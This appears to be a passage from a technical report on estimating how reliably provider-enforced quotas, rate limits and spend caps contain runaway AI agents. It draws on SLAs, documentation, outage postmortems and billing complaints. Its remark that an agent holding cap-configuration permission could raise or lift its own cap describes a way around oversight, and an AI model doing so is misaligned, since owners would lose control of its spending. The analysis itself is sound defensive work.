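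AWS calculates uptime by averaging availability over five-minute intervals, and it counts any interval in which the customer sent no requests as fully available. The resulting percentage can greatly overstate the service's reliability for an agent that works only part of the day. If an agent works one hour a day and the gateway is down for that whole hour on one day in thirty, the outage affects 12 of the month's 8,640 intervals. The calculated uptime is 99.86%, although the gateway was down for 3.3% of the agent's working time.

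All three companies exclude problems outside their control and problems caused by the customer's own systems. Google and Microsoft also exclude errors that result from quotas. Microsoft excludes previews and free services, and AWS offers SLAs only for paid services in general release. A spend cap that comes free with an account may therefore have no SLA of its own, and a preview such as AgentCore payments would not have one either.

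When a provider misses its uptime target, the customer has to file a claim to get a credit. A company that spends $2,000 a month on Azure's models and gets 99.5% uptime can claim $200 off its bill. Under all three agreements, such credits are the customer's only remedy. If a cap failed and an agent spent an extra $9,000 without encountering any errors, the customer would get nothing under the SLA. The target percentage is the threshold below which customers can claim credits, and actual uptime may be much better or worse.

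### Why uptime does not measure whether a limit holds

A web service answers each request with a status code. Codes in the 200s mean success, those in the 400s mean something was wrong with the request, and those in the 500s mean the server failed. An agent that exceeds a working limit typically gets a 429, the code for too many requests, but if the limit fails dangerously, the agent gets a 200, the same as for a permitted request.

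Service level agreements cover server failures, so a forbidden request that gets through does not lower the calculated uptime. AWS and Microsoft count it as a success. Google counts only requests that would normally succeed, so it excludes forbidden requests.

API Gateway's availability figure does not measure whether its quotas are enforced, because neither refusing a request nor serving one over quota counts as an internal error. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 requests in five minutes, 9,000 of them over its quota, and 10 of the permitted requests fail with internal errors. Availability for the interval is 99.9% whether the gateway serves all 9,000 excess requests or refuses them all.

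Most of the downtime that an SLA counts carries no risk of overspending, because an agent whose requests all fail cannot buy anything. The risk arises when the limiter is down but the service behind it is still running. If the provider has designed the limiter to fail open so that customers notice nothing, even a long limiter fault adds no downtime under the SLA.

### The conversion that does work

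An analyst can still relate unavailability to p(open), using two further numbers:

p(open) = U × k × f

U is the fraction of time the checking system is down. The factor k is how many times more likely a demand is to arrive during an outage than if demands came at random, so U × k is the probability that a given demand arrives during an outage, and it cannot exceed 1. The factor f is the fraction of those demands on which the limit fails open for long enough to matter. For a spend cap, that means long enough for total spending to exceed the tolerated loss.

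For example, suppose U is 0.001, the Azure figure. Suppose also that outages make agents retry, so that demands are ten times as likely during an outage (k = 10), and that the limit is open for half of those demands (f = 0.5). Then p(open) = 0.001 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one demand in 200. This result depends far more on the assumptions about k and f than on the SLA. With the same 99.9% promise, p(open) is 0.00005 if k = 1 and f = 0.05, but 0.05, a thousand times higher, if k = 50 and f = 1.

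The agreement supplies only one of the three terms, U, and only approximately. Its figure applies to the service that the customer pays for, not to the system that checks the limit, so an analyst who uses it assumes that the two break about equally often.

The result is also only one of the five parts of the PFD. In the earlier invented example, raising p(open) from 0.001 to 0.005 increases the total only from 0.102 to 0.106, so negotiating a better SLA would add almost no protection against a runaway agent.

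Technical documentation is a better source for f. f is close to 1 for limits that depend on Google Cloud's quota call, which fails open by instruction, and close to 0 for Envoy's permission filter, which fails closed by default. The documentation can also show whether the provider intends the limit to stop this kind of accident at all.

### Limits that the provider disclaims

A company that puts its web services behind API Gateway can give an agent a key with a quota of, say, 10,000 requests a month. AWS says in *Usage plans and API keys for REST APIs in API Gateway* that these quotas "are not hard limits" and that it applies them on a best-effort basis. It tells customers not to rely on them to control costs or block access, and suggests AWS Budgets for monitoring costs and its web firewall for managing requests.

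Some of the overrun is deliberate, and an analyst can calculate it. According to AWS's *Throttle requests to your REST APIs for better throughput in API Gateway*, the rate limiter uses a token bucket. The bucket starts full, each request takes one token, and new tokens arrive at a fixed rate. If the bucket holds 100 tokens and gains 10 a second, an agent can make 100 + 10 × 10 = 200 requests in the first ten seconds, twice what the steady rate would allow. AWS says other factors can also cause overruns but does not name them or give a maximum, so the calculation describes normal behavior without providing an upper bound.

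A quota like this does not meet the specificity requirement for an independent protection layer, because AWS does not intend it to control costs. The analyst should give it no credit against overspending, which means assigning it a PFD of 1.

AWS promises only best-effort enforcement of usage plan quotas, so it can loosen enforcement at any time without breaking that promise. The quota might well hold 999 times in 1,000, and a customer could keep a log to prove it, but that record wouldn't oblige AWS to maintain the same reliability. AWS's warning may reflect legal caution more than engineering limits, but the customer would still have little recourse. The API Gateway SLA excludes problems that result from ignoring the best practices in AWS's developer guide, which include not relying on usage plans to control costs.

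AWS also advises against using API keys to decide who may do what. A key valid for one service in a usage plan works for every service in that plan, so an agent meant only to read invoices might also be able to issue refunds. AWS recommends its access roles or a separate authorization step instead. An analyst can consider crediting the roles or the authorization step as permission checks, but not the key.

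Cloudflare gives a similar warning about the rate limiter in Workers, its service for running customers' code at locations around the world. Cloudflare's *Rate Limiting* explains that each location keeps its own count, so a limit of 100 requests a minute allows 500 if an agent's traffic passes through five locations. Within one location, each running copy of the code checks a locally stored count that Cloudflare updates in the background, so a burst of requests can exceed the limit before the update arrives.

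The limiter also checks the count before adding the new request. Developers can give expensive requests more weight, so if the count is at 99 out of 100, a request with a weight of 10 still passes and raises the total to 109. The limiter only reports whether a request is over the limit, so it blocks nothing unless the developer's own code refuses the request.

Cloudflare gives no maximum for how far traffic can exceed the limit. Classmethod's *I researched how to introduce rate limiting to a site* describes a user's test in which most of a burst far above the limit went through. For a strict limit, Cloudflare recommends building one with Durable Objects, a feature that can keep one central counter and update it before allowing each request. The ordinary limiter deserves no credit where exceeding the count is itself the accident. It might deserve some where the tolerated loss is many times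 the limit, but only if the customer's own tests support it.

### A hard limit with no stated delay

OpenAI's wording is more favorable. *Spend limits* distinguishes a spend alert from a hard limit, which makes requests fail once recorded spending reaches the chosen amount. A hard limit can cover a whole organization, so an agent cannot avoid it by switching to another project in that organization. OpenAI presents the hard limit as a way to enforce a monthly cap, which is also what the analyst would use it for.

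The hard limit has its own switch. If an owner enters $500 but does not turn on enforcement, the provider does not cap spending. That case counts toward p(absent).

Providers don't enforce limits instantly. OpenAI expects a small amount of extra usage while enforcement takes effect across its systems, but it doesn't say how long that takes or give a maximum for the extra usage. Google estimates a delay of about 10 minutes for the Gemini API, which an analyst can at least use in a calculation.

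Without a stated delay, the analyst can still ask how long a delay the scenario can stand. With a cap C, a tolerated loss L and a spending rate r, the longest acceptable delay is

d = (L − C) / r

With the earlier $500 cap and a tolerated loss of $1,000, an agent that spends $20 a minute takes 25 minutes to go from the cap to the tolerated loss. At $120 a minute it takes about 4 minutes, and ten such agents running together take 25 seconds. A one-minute delay in enforcing the cap would be acceptable in the first two cases but not the third. OpenAI's documentation does not rule out crediting the limit as protection, but an analyst needs a measured delay before crediting it against fast spending.

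### The conditions on Google's spend caps

Google Cloud's documentation for spend caps is unusually detailed, and much of the detail concerns situations in which a cap stops protecting the customer. Four of these conditions can be turned into checks:

| Condition | What goes unprotected | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Each cap covers one project and one service | Spending anywhere else | Set a cap for every eligible pair |
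| Requests in progress run to completion | Jobs that started before the cap took effect | Limit the size of a single job |
| A cap does not trigger again after a manual lift | The rest of the month | Raise the amount, which re-arms the cap |
| Moving a project to another billing account deletes its caps | All later spending under the new account | Recreate the caps as part of the move |

Because each cap covers only one service in one project, a company with six projects that each use all four eligible services needs 24 caps. If it sets each at $500 a month, its agents can spend $12,000 a month without any cap failing, even if the caps take effect without delay. The tolerated loss has to cover the sum of all the caps that one accident could reach. The company cannot replace them with one large cap, because Google Cloud does not support caps that span several projects or services. Customers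 who buy through a reseller cannot use these caps, and an agent with permission to create projects can create one that has no cap.

Administrators can easily run into the rule about manual lifts because Google does not let anyone edit a cap while it is blocking usage. To raise a $500 cap to $800 mid-month, an administrator has to lift the cap and then change the amount. The blocked services start working again once the cap is lifted, so an administrator in a hurry has little reason to go back and change the amount.

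Suppose someone lifts the cap twice a year, on average halfway through the month, and it stays off until the month ends. The cap is then off for one month in twelve. If demands arrive at random, this habit alone makes p(absent) about 0.08. But demands may not arrive at random, because people lift caps in months of heavy use, when another runaway is probably also more likely.

This fault is easy to find because Google's budget dashboard marks such a cap as "Lifted". Someone who checked weekly would find it after half a week on average. Two lifts a year would then leave the cap off for about 7 days in 365, which lowers p(absent) to roughly 0.02. This is the λT/2 formula again, applied to human error instead of equipment failure.

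The check assumes that only people can lift the cap. Google requires a specific permission to configure spend caps, and an administrator can grant it for a single project. Customers can also manage these caps through an API. If the agent's credentials include that permission, the agent could raise or lift its own cap, so the cap would not be independent of the agent.

A second cap adds little protection. Google prevents users from creating two budgets with the same scope, but a customer can cap the Gemini API in both AI Studio and Cloud Billing. The cap that receives usage data faster triggers first, which might shorten the delay a little. Both caps depend on Google's metering of the same usage, so an analyst should count them as one layer.

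### What silence is worth

A provider's warning about its own limit is stronger evidence than its promises, because a seller has little commercial reason to make a product sound worse than it is. The analyst should therefore give no credit to API Gateway quotas for controlling cost, to API Gateway's API keys for checking permissions, or to Cloudflare's ordinary limiter where a count must be strict. OpenAI's hard limits and Google's spend caps may still qualify for credit, subject to their conditions and to the ceiling of 0.1.

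The absence of a warning is much weaker evidence. An earlier version of Cloudflare's page described the Workers limiter as "intentionally designed to not be used as an accurate accounting system". The current version omits that sentence but still describes locally stored counts that lag behind the traffic. Someone who compared only the explicit warnings might conclude the limiter had become accurate.

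The lack of a documented weakness is stronger evidence that a limit works if providers usually disclose weaknesses. Imagine 200 limits, of which 100 sometimes let too much through. If providers document the weakness in 70 of those 100, then 130 limits have no warning, and 30 of them (23%) sometimes let too much through. If providers document only 20, then 180 limits have no warning, and 80 of them (44%) have the weakness. The lack of a warning lowers the probability of a weakness from 50% in both cases, but only slightly in the second. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real disclosure rate.

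None of the three SLAs promises that limits will hold, so a customer cannot get the failure rate from the contract. This omission does not show that the limits fail often or that the providers have no internal figures.

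## Outage reports and status pages

p(open) depends on how long the limit itself let forbidden actions through, which is different from the downtime an SLA allows before the provider owes credits. Providers publish some of this information in short status page notices when something breaks, and after a serious incident many also publish a postmortem that explains the cause and the planned repairs. An analyst can use these to count only the minutes during which a forbidden action could have succeeded.

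### Coding the incidents

The analyst starts by choosing a period, preferably a year or more. The choice should come before any reading, because a period drawn around a famous outage will exaggerate the risk. The next step is to read every report on the controlling service, meaning the system that checks the limit. For a quota on a Google Cloud API, that is Service Control and not the API that the agent calls. The analyst codes each incident as a safe failure, a dangerous failure or, if the report doesn't settle the matter, unclear. Then

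D = dangerous minutes / minutes in the period

D replaces U × f in the earlier formula because it directly measures the share of time the limit was open. So p(open) = D × k, where k again allows for demands being more likely during a fault.

Suppose a year of reports contains ten safe incidents, a dangerous one that lasted 90 minutes and an unclear one that lasted 300. A year has 525,600 minutes, so D is 0.00017 without the unclear incident and 0.00074 with it. The analyst should keep both figures. Some dangerous incidents will be bugs in a checker that was running, which belong under p(wrong). The total is the same whichever term includes them, as long as each is counted only once.

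Analysts have to read the text of incident reports because the structured data doesn't record the direction of the failure (open or closed). Google Cloud (2026) publishes a feed with fields for each incident's start, end, severity, affected products and type of impact. Three incidents in it began in September and October 2026. A technician unplugged the wrong fiber-optic cables (4 hours 11 minutes), misdirected traffic overloaded some storage servers (18 hours 11 minutes), and a cable fault cut the power to a data center in London (6 hours 8 minutes). In all three, customers' requests failed or slowed down. The incidents lasted 28.5 hours in total and, by Google's account, involved no dangerous failure of a customer's limit. An analyst who divided the 28.5 hours by the two months would wrongly conclude that limits were open 2% of the time.

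How long a notice stays open is an even worse guide. According to Pingoru's *Cloudflare Outage History* (2026), at least one Cloudflare incident was open during 41% of the hours in April 2026, and during every hour of September. Most of Cloudflare was obviously working during those hours. Many notices concern one small feature, and staff often leave a notice open for hours after a fix while they watch the results.

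IsDown's *Cloudflare Outage History* (2026) lists 734 incidents in 12 months. Reading them all, at three minutes each, would take about 37 hours. Searching the titles for "rate limit" is much quicker but misses any fault that Cloudflare filed under another name. Skipping the incidents marked "minor" would be a mistake, because a limit that is no longer enforced may hardly disturb anyone's traffic.

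### Google's outage of June 12, 2025

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a Google Cloud customer, reproduces Google's full account of its largest outage of 2025. On May 29, two weeks before the outage, Google added code to Service Control for additional quota checks. Engineers released it one region at a time, which normally catches faults early, but the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and no such policy existed yet. The code could not handle missing values. It also lacked a feature flag, a switch that turns on new code for a few projects at a time, but it did have a "red button" for turning off that one part of the system.

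At about 10:45 Pacific time on June 12, a policy change with blank fields entered the database where Service Control reads its quotas. Google copies that database around the world, so every region had the blank fields within seconds. Service Control crashed when it tried to read them, restarted and crashed again.

Service Control has to approve each request, so requests failed while it was crashing. ThousandEyes, a company that measures internet services from outside, recorded timeouts and a mixture of error codes. Its *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) suggests that some copies of Service Control crashed partway through a request, while others read the blank fields as "no permissions" and refused. These are all safe failures when an agent is trying to exceed a quota, because they block its requests. So f was close to 0 at first, although Google's instruction to fail open on the quota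 call would lead an analyst to expect a value close to 1. Instructions to programmers evidently do not determine how the whole system behaves when its checker crashes.

Google's engineers were investigating within 2 minutes and knew the cause within 10. Within 40 minutes they had pressed the red button everywhere, and most regions began to recover. In the large Iowa region, the restarting copies of Service Control all queried the database at the same time and overloaded it, so recovery there took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) reports that the outage affected GitLab, a code-hosting company, for 2 hours 56 minutes.

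The red button changes how an analyst should code the incident. Google's first summary, reposted in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, attributes the recovery to bypassing the offending quota check. Service Control was then approving requests without that check:

| Time from the start | State of the system | Code for a quota |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 minutes | Service Control crashes and requests fail | Safe |
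| 40 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes | Most regions recover with the check off; Iowa is still overloaded | Safe in Iowa, unclear elsewhere |
| After full recovery | Requests succeed; the check is off for an unstated time | Unclear |

Turning the check off probably created little danger, because it had never run before that morning and customers most likely went back to the enforcement they had in May. But Google doesn't say when the check came back on or which quotas depended on it. If it stayed off for two days, D for the year would be 2/365, or about 0.0055, for a customer whose quota depended on it, and zero for a customer whose quota didn't. The hours of outage that made the news don't add to D in either case.

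Outside measurements cannot resolve this, because a successful request looks the same whether it passed the check or skipped it. ThousandEyes saw successful responses in some regions during the outage and offers three possible explanations: the bad data had not arrived, Google had already corrected it, or Service Control was temporarily skipping the failed checks.

The outage also disabled some human safeguards. It took down the systems behind Google's status page, which delayed the first notice by about an hour, and some customers lost monitoring they ran on Google Cloud. A company that counts a Google quota as one layer and an employee watching a Google-hosted dashboard as another cannot treat the two as independent, because on June 12 that employee might have seen nothing.

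### Repairs that make a limit weaker

After the outage, Google promised to rebuild Service Control so that each function "fails open" and the system can still serve requests when a check breaks. Customers who had lost their websites for three hours would welcome this, but it raises f, the estimate of how often provider-enforced limits fail, because requests over a limit can go through while its check is broken.

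Suppose Service Control is down for three hours a year. If it refuses every request in that time, there are no dangerous minutes and p(open) is zero. If it lets every request through, D is 3/8,760, or 0.00034, and with k = 10, p(open) is 0.0034. Google also promised repairs that should make crashes rarer, including feature flags for critical software and slower copying of global data. If these cut the downtime tenfold, p(open) would fall to 0.00034, which is still higher than before the repairs. In general, p(open) rises whenever f grows by a larger factor than U shrinks. For example, if a broken checker used to let through 2% of requests and now lets through all of them, it would have to break one-fiftieth as often to keep p(open) the same.

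The redesign would also make this kind of failure harder to detect. The June crash was obvious within minutes because requests were failing everywhere. If the same crash happened under the new design, requests would succeed, customers would notice nothing, and Google might see no outage worth reporting. The status page would therefore show fewer outages even though the quota had become weaker.

Service Control checks both authorization and quotas. Google's promise to make it fail open doesn't distinguish between the two, although failing open is much more dangerous for an authorization check.

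Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of many websites and filters their traffic, had two large outages that winter and responded similarly. The first, on November 18, began with a file that its bot detector uses to tell people from programs. A database change doubled the file's size, which put it over a built-in limit, and the software crashed. In its report, Cloudflare (2025) promised to add more switches for turning features off and to review how its core software handles errors, but it did not promise to fail open.

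That outage caused both safe and dangerous failures. Cloudflare's newer software returned errors. The older software gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who block likely bots turned away real people. Cloudflare's login service refused most new logins. These are all safe failures. The email filter lost access to one source of sender reputation data and caught less spam, which is a dangerous failure, though Cloudflare found no critical effect on customers. An analyst therefore has to code an incident separately for each control, because a single label for the whole outage would be wrong for at least one of them. Most customers also could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard, so an owner would have had trouble tightening a limit during the outage.

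On December 5 engineers used one of those switches to turn off an internal testing tool, and an old bug made the software return errors for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for about 25 minutes. This time Cloudflare (2025) explicitly promised "Fail-Open" error handling, in which software that finds a corrupt configuration file will return to a known good state or "pass traffic without scoring". It added that some services would probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed. Two weeks later, Cloudflare wrote in *Code Orange* (2025) that traffic should have passed by default when the bot detector failed.

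By May 2026 Cloudflare had finished the work, with a more careful design than it had promised in December. The software first tries the last configuration that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If that is impossible, it fails open or closed, depending on which Cloudflare's engineers judged better for that product. The bot detector fails open. Failing stale preserves most of a limit's protection, because the rule usually hasn't changed since the last working configuration. But if an owner has just lowered a cap or revoked a key, the software may go on applying the old setting.

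The period for counting incidents should start no earlier than the last known change in how the control fails, because earlier incidents come from a system that no longer exists. An analyst who classified the 2025 failures of Cloudflare's bot detector would find that it mostly failed safe, but would be wrong to assume the same for 2027. If the provider lets customers choose whether a limit fails open or closed, the customer should choose closed for any limit it wants to count as a protection layer.

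### A rate limit that miscounted

On April 20, 2026, Cloudflare reported that some requests handled by Workers might not be enforcing rate-limit counts correctly. This is probably a dangerous failure, although a wrong count could in principle also be too high. According to Pingoru's *Rulesets Rate Limiting accuracy* (2026), Cloudflare opened the notice at 10:13 UTC, posted a fix 55 minutes later and closed the incident 12 hours 50 minutes after opening it.

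If one such fault happens each year, D is between 0.0001 (55/525,600) and 0.0015 (770/525,600). The lower figure is right if the fix worked everywhere at once, and the higher one if the fault lasted until Cloudflare closed the notice. D is probably nearer the lower figure, since Cloudflare spent the time after the fix monitoring.

These figures treat every request as affected, but Cloudflare wrote only "some". If the fault removed the limit completely for 1% of customers and left the rest alone, D can be multiplied by that share, which lowers it to between 0.000001 and 0.000015. Multiplying is wrong if the fault missed 1% of every customer's requests. Each customer with a limit of 1,000 requests a minute could then send about 1,010, which hardly anyone would call a failure. If the fault missed half of the requests, each could send 2,000, and whether that counts as a failure depends on the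 tolerated loss.

The start of the fault is also uncertain. Cloudflare's first notice already had the status "identified", so the fault began before the notice, and 55 minutes is not a true minimum. The gap between a fault's start and its first notice can be long. Cloudflare's *Bot Management Issues* (2026) reports that a review of an incident closed on May 18 traced the impact back to before April 1, at least 47 days earlier. If a rate limit had been open for that long, D for the year would be about 0.13, roughly a hundred times the upper figure for the April fault. Cloudflare also switched off the affected detections during the repair, as Google had done with its quota check.

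IsDown's *Cloudflare WAF* (2025) reports another fault like the one in April. On November 7, 2025, some rate-limit rules were not taking effect for customers whom Cloudflare had moved from an older version of the product. Cloudflare posted a fix 31 minutes after the notice. Most of the other notices concern limits that blocked too much: IsDown's *Rate Limiting counting issue* (2025) from August, IsDown's *Issues with Rate Limiting Rules* (2025) from October, a second *Cloudflare WAF* notice from November 6, and IsDown's *Workers Rate limit Degradation* (2026) from January. IsDown's *Issues with Ratelimit Rule modifications* (2025) describes a two-hour fault during which customers had trouble creating or editing rules. Existing limits presumably held, but an owner might have been unable to add or tighten one to restrain a runaway agent.

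| Date | Fault | Time until closed | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 6, 2025 | Trouble creating or editing rules | About 2 hours | Unclear |
| August 22, 2025 | Wrong counts could block traffic | 3 days | Safe |
| October 10, 2025 | Limits triggered too early | About 17 hours | Safe |
| November 6, 2025 | Some migrated rules triggered too early | 4 hours or more | Safe |
| November 7, 2025 | Some migrated rules had no effect | About 6 hours | Dangerous |
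| January 28, 2026 | Workers limits triggered below the set level | 5 hours or more | Safe |
| April 20, 2026 | Some requests not counted correctly | 12 hours 50 minutes | Dangerous |

From May 2025 to April 2026, the two dangerous faults lasted 86 minutes in total if each ended when it was fixed, or about 1,130 minutes if each lasted until Cloudflare closed the notice. D for the year is therefore between 0.00016 and 0.0021. Reading all the year's incidents might reveal other dangerous faults whose titles do not mention rate limits.

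Even if the list is complete, two events give only a rough estimate of the rate. If such faults occur at random, the 95% confidence interval for two in a year runs from one every four years to seven a year.

A customer can get a more accurate estimate than the average across customers by checking which faults applied to it. The November 7 fault affected only customers who had migrated from the older product and whose limits depend on response codes, such as a limit on failed logins. Those customers should count every minute of the fault, without scaling the total down by the small share of customers affected. Customers who never used the older product can leave those minutes out.

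### What outage datasets contain

*Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) collects outage records on a much larger scale. It covers failures of cloud platforms, websites and online games from various years between 2007 and 2024, using providers' status pages, sites such as Downdetector where users report problems, and player counts for online games. The services range from AWS to Minecraft, but the summary of them lists no company that mainly sells language models.

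Each line in the standardized files has a start time, an end time and a severity between 0 and 1, which the researchers treat in their simulations as the share of machines or requests that fail. There is no code for a request that succeeded when it should not have. The researchers define a failure as a service being unable to provide some of its functions to some of its users. That could cover a limit that isn't enforced, but nothing in the files would distinguish it from a crash. They also sorted a year of Azure and Google incidents by cause, using categories such as configuration, code, overload and network. These categories don't show whether a failure blocked requests or let them through, since a configuration error can do either.

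Their method detects failures by looking for a sudden rise in users' complaints or, for games, a sudden drop in players. It cannot detect a limit that fails open, permitting what it should block, because that causes neither change.

An analyst can still use the archive to estimate k. Talluri and colleagues found that cloud and web services fail more often on weekdays, and they suspect this is because engineers release new versions then. Many agents also do most of their work on weekdays. If an agent runs for 40 of the week's 168 hours and every fault falls within those hours, k is 168/40, or 4.2, before accounting for outages that make agents retry. Among incidents with a stated cause, configuration errors were the most common. The outages at Google and Cloudflare also all started with a change to configuration or permissions.

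The researchers' method for handling free text could also shorten the 37 hours of reading. Three language models extracted details from the reports and voted on the answers. The researchers used this method only for details on which the models were more than 70% accurate when tested against human coding. Newer models should do better, but dangerous incidents are so rare that even a small error rate matters. If 2 of 734 incidents are dangerous and a model wrongly flags 5% of the others, it produces about 37 false alarms. A person would need to read every incident the model flags and a sample of those it doesn't.

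### Nobody complains when a request succeeds

Providers leave many failures off their status pages, even ones that annoy customers. Talluri and colleagues compared AWS's notices with users' complaints and found that only two of AWS's four major incidents matched a burst of complaints. For minor incidents at the services they compared, notices and complaints overlapped little in either direction. They note that operators rarely make all their failures public. Dangerous failures are even harder to find, because customers have little reason to complain about them and the provider's alarms are unlikely to go off.

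In both of Cloudflare's winter outages, automated checks or alerts detected the problem within about three minutes. Such alarms respond to errors and failed tests, which a limit that lets everything through may never produce. A customer whose agent gets 5,000 requests through a limit of 1,000 sees a program that is working well, while users who reach a limit too early complain the same day.

Wrongful permits are often noticed only when they break something else. For example, in an October 2026 storage incident at Google, a configuration update bypassed the internal logic that normally steers traffic away from servers with little spare capacity. Google noticed within an hour because the overloaded servers started to reject customers' uploads. If those servers had had more spare capacity, the bypass might have lasted for months.

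To allow for this, let q be the share of dangerous faults that are publicly reported, so that the corrected figure is D/q. Nobody has measured q, but Cloudflare's rate-limit notices allow a crude guess. They describe four safe faults, which blocked too much, and two dangerous ones, which blocked too little. If bugs in a counter are equally likely to cause either kind, and if complaints expose every safe fault, then about four dangerous faults happened and Cloudflare reported half of them, so q is 0.5. Neither assumption has much support, and with six incidents the ratio could easily be due to chance. If q were 0.1, the range of 0.00016 to 0.0021 would become 0.0016 to 0.021.

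A clean status page is therefore weak evidence that the limits worked. Finding no dangerous incidents in a year might mean that there were none, or that there were several and nobody noticed. Dividing the count by q cannot correct for this, because zero divided by any q is still zero. Spend cap failures are somewhat more likely to be noticed, because the customer eventually receives the bill.

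## Spend-cap overruns and billing incidents

Customers billed far above their cap often complain on the provider's own forum. Each complaint describes an apparent limit failure, and some give the cap and the charge to the cent. An analyst can treat these complaints as failure data, but users often write them before knowing what happened, and providers rarely confirm them in public.

To classify a complaint, the analyst needs to know whether the user had set a hard limit or only an alert, how far spending exceeded it and how long that took. The provider may not agree that the limit failed. Google made its spend caps generally available in late 2026 and still bills customers for overruns during the enforcement delay, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026).

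### Ten complaints

The ten complaints below come from Google's and OpenAI's forums, and all figures are as reported by the users. For prepaid accounts, total use is the credit plus the debt. The last column classifies the failures using the five ways a limit can fail: absent, out of scope, open, wrong and late.

| Account | Limit | Total use | Ratio | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini project, May 2026 | €600 | €1,006.55 | 1.7 | Late |
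| Gemini search charges, April 2026 | Not given | €290 for searches | Unknown | Wrong |
| OpenAI prepaid credit, April 2026 | $5 | $568.88 | 114 | Late |
| OpenAI prepaid credit, June 2026 | $10 | $469.56 | 47 | Late |
| OpenAI test project | $1 | Over $1 | Over 1 | Absent |
| OpenAI project, spring 2026 | $1,000 | $1,800 | 1.8 | Absent |
| OpenAI account, older | $110 | $489 | 4.4 | Unclear |
| OpenAI account, older | $5 | $148 | 30 | Unclear |
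| OpenAI account, older | $50 | $1,200 | 24 | Unclear |
| OpenAI account, older | $1 | $20 | 20 | Late |

The €600 case comes from David (2026), in *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*. David's billing page showed a jump of €409.29 on May 30 and 31. If that figure and the total count the same charges, charges stood at about €597 before the jump, so nearly all of the jump came after the cap should have taken effect. The title suggests that a stranger may have copied the API key from the client bundle, which is the code that a website sends to each visitor's browser.

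A stolen key would explain why spending rose, but not why it continued past €600. The delay in Google's caps might explain the overrun. In *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* (2026), another user reported that someone had run up about $6,000 within 40 minutes, or $150 a minute. At a similar rate, David's overrun would have taken about three minutes, well within the roughly 10 minutes that Google says its caps take to work. But if the spending was spread evenly over the two days, it averaged only €0.14 a minute, and a working cap would have stopped it less than €2 past the limit. David gives no hourly figures, but the delay is the more likely explanation because people who steal keys tend to use them quickly.

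The provider publicly confirmed that a cap had failed in only one of the ten cases, which involved charges for Google search. In early April 2026, some developers who had connected a Gemini model to Google search saw their costs jump although they were sending no more requests than before. The opening post of *Sudden Cost Spike with gemini-3-flash-preview Despite Decreased Usage (April 2026)* (2026) reports costs of ₩694,000 for one week. Another user in the thread reported €290 in search charges on €10 of model queries, which a spend cap neither stopped nor displayed. Google attributed the problem to a billing bug that had overcharged for searches from April 7 to 14. It later said it had reproduced the caps' failure to apply to the overcharged amount and was looking for a fix.

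This failure belongs under p(wrong), because the cap's running total left out money that Google was charging. Whether there was a demand is less clear, since no agent had overspent. An analyst studying runaway agents should leave the case out unless the cap also misses genuine search charges. If it does, an agent could spend any amount on searches without reaching its cap, which would be a failure of scope.

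A cap stops a billing error only if the erroneous amount enters the total that the cap checks, and in April 2026 the erroneous amount did not enter that total. The case also weakens an argument for caps that PPC Land made about an earlier Google bug. In August 2025 that bug charged developers for images they had never made, and PPC Land argued that a cap of, say, $100 would have stopped the charges.

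Prepaid credit is a simple spend cap: service should stop when the money runs out. *$563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account* (2026), posted on OpenAI's forum on April 24, describes how an automated agent called OpenClaw took an account with $5 of credit $563.88 into debt. The user says that OpenAI billed more than 23 million tokens, the small pieces of text by which it charges, after the credit was gone, and quotes a support representative as saying that prepaid credits "do not always function as an immediate hard stop". That suggests the cap took effect late, but the user also says that OpenAI was refusing requests during the same period. The limit held and the bill was wrong if OpenAI refused all of them, but the limit partly failed if some of the agent's retries got through.

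A stolen key is more likely in the other prepaid case. In *Negative Credit Balance* (June 2026), Shiraj02011 reported that $10 of credit had become a debt of $459.56. OpenAI's records showed 458 requests, of which the user recognized 60 to 70. The recognized requests cost about $9, or $0.14 each, while the rest averaged about $1.17. The eightfold difference suggests that somebody else used the key for different work, although the user denied a leak. An OpenAI employee advised replacing any key that might be exposed. Even if a thief used the key, spending should have stopped soon after the credit reached zero.

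Only one of the ten users deliberately tried to exceed a limit. In *Project limits not being respected*, the user gave an OpenAI test project a $1 budget, spent past it, received a warning email and kept making calls without restriction. Slow metering cannot explain this, because OpenAI had already registered the overrun when it sent the email. The user later reported that OpenAI's support had confirmed that project limits now only sent notifications and that the documentation was wrong, which means the project had no enforced limit. The same is probably true of the project in *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, which spent $1,800 against a $1,000 cap while the dashboard still showed green.

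The four older complaints date from when OpenAI offered what it called a hard limit. *API charged $300+ above spending hard limit* contains two of them, from users with limits of $110 and $5. *Exceeding Budget Constraints* reports $1,200 charged against a limit of $50. None of these users found a cause. One person in the first thread wrote that OpenAI had silently corrected the balance a month later, so some of the excess may have been an accounting error.

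The ratio of 20 in the last row is misleading. In *My usage is permanently increasing, past hard limit*, the user seems to have set the $1 limit only after spending about $13. Recorded usage then kept rising by about $1 an hour, possibly because OpenAI's meter registered earlier requests late.

### Stolen keys and caps that rise by themselves

Many other complaints about huge bills do not describe cap failures. *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours* (zanbezi) describes a project with an €80 budget alert but no cap. Somebody used the project's browser key to run up more than €54,000 in Gemini charges overnight. The alerts arrived hours late, when costs had reached about €28,000, and the rest appeared as Google's cost reports caught up. An analyst can use this incident as evidence about spend alerts and the people who respond to them, but should not count it as a cap failure.

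If a cap was in place, overspending through a stolen key still counts as a cap failure, because a cap should stop a thief as well as a runaway agent. But the size of the overrun may not be a good guide to what a customer's own agents would cause, since they may spend far more slowly than a thief.

Some caps also rise without any action by the customer. Google sets a ceiling on each billing account according to its usage tier and automatically moves accounts to higher tiers. *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a $250 ceiling can become $100,000 once an account is more than a month old and has spent $1,000 over its lifetime. Google has said it will keep this policy.

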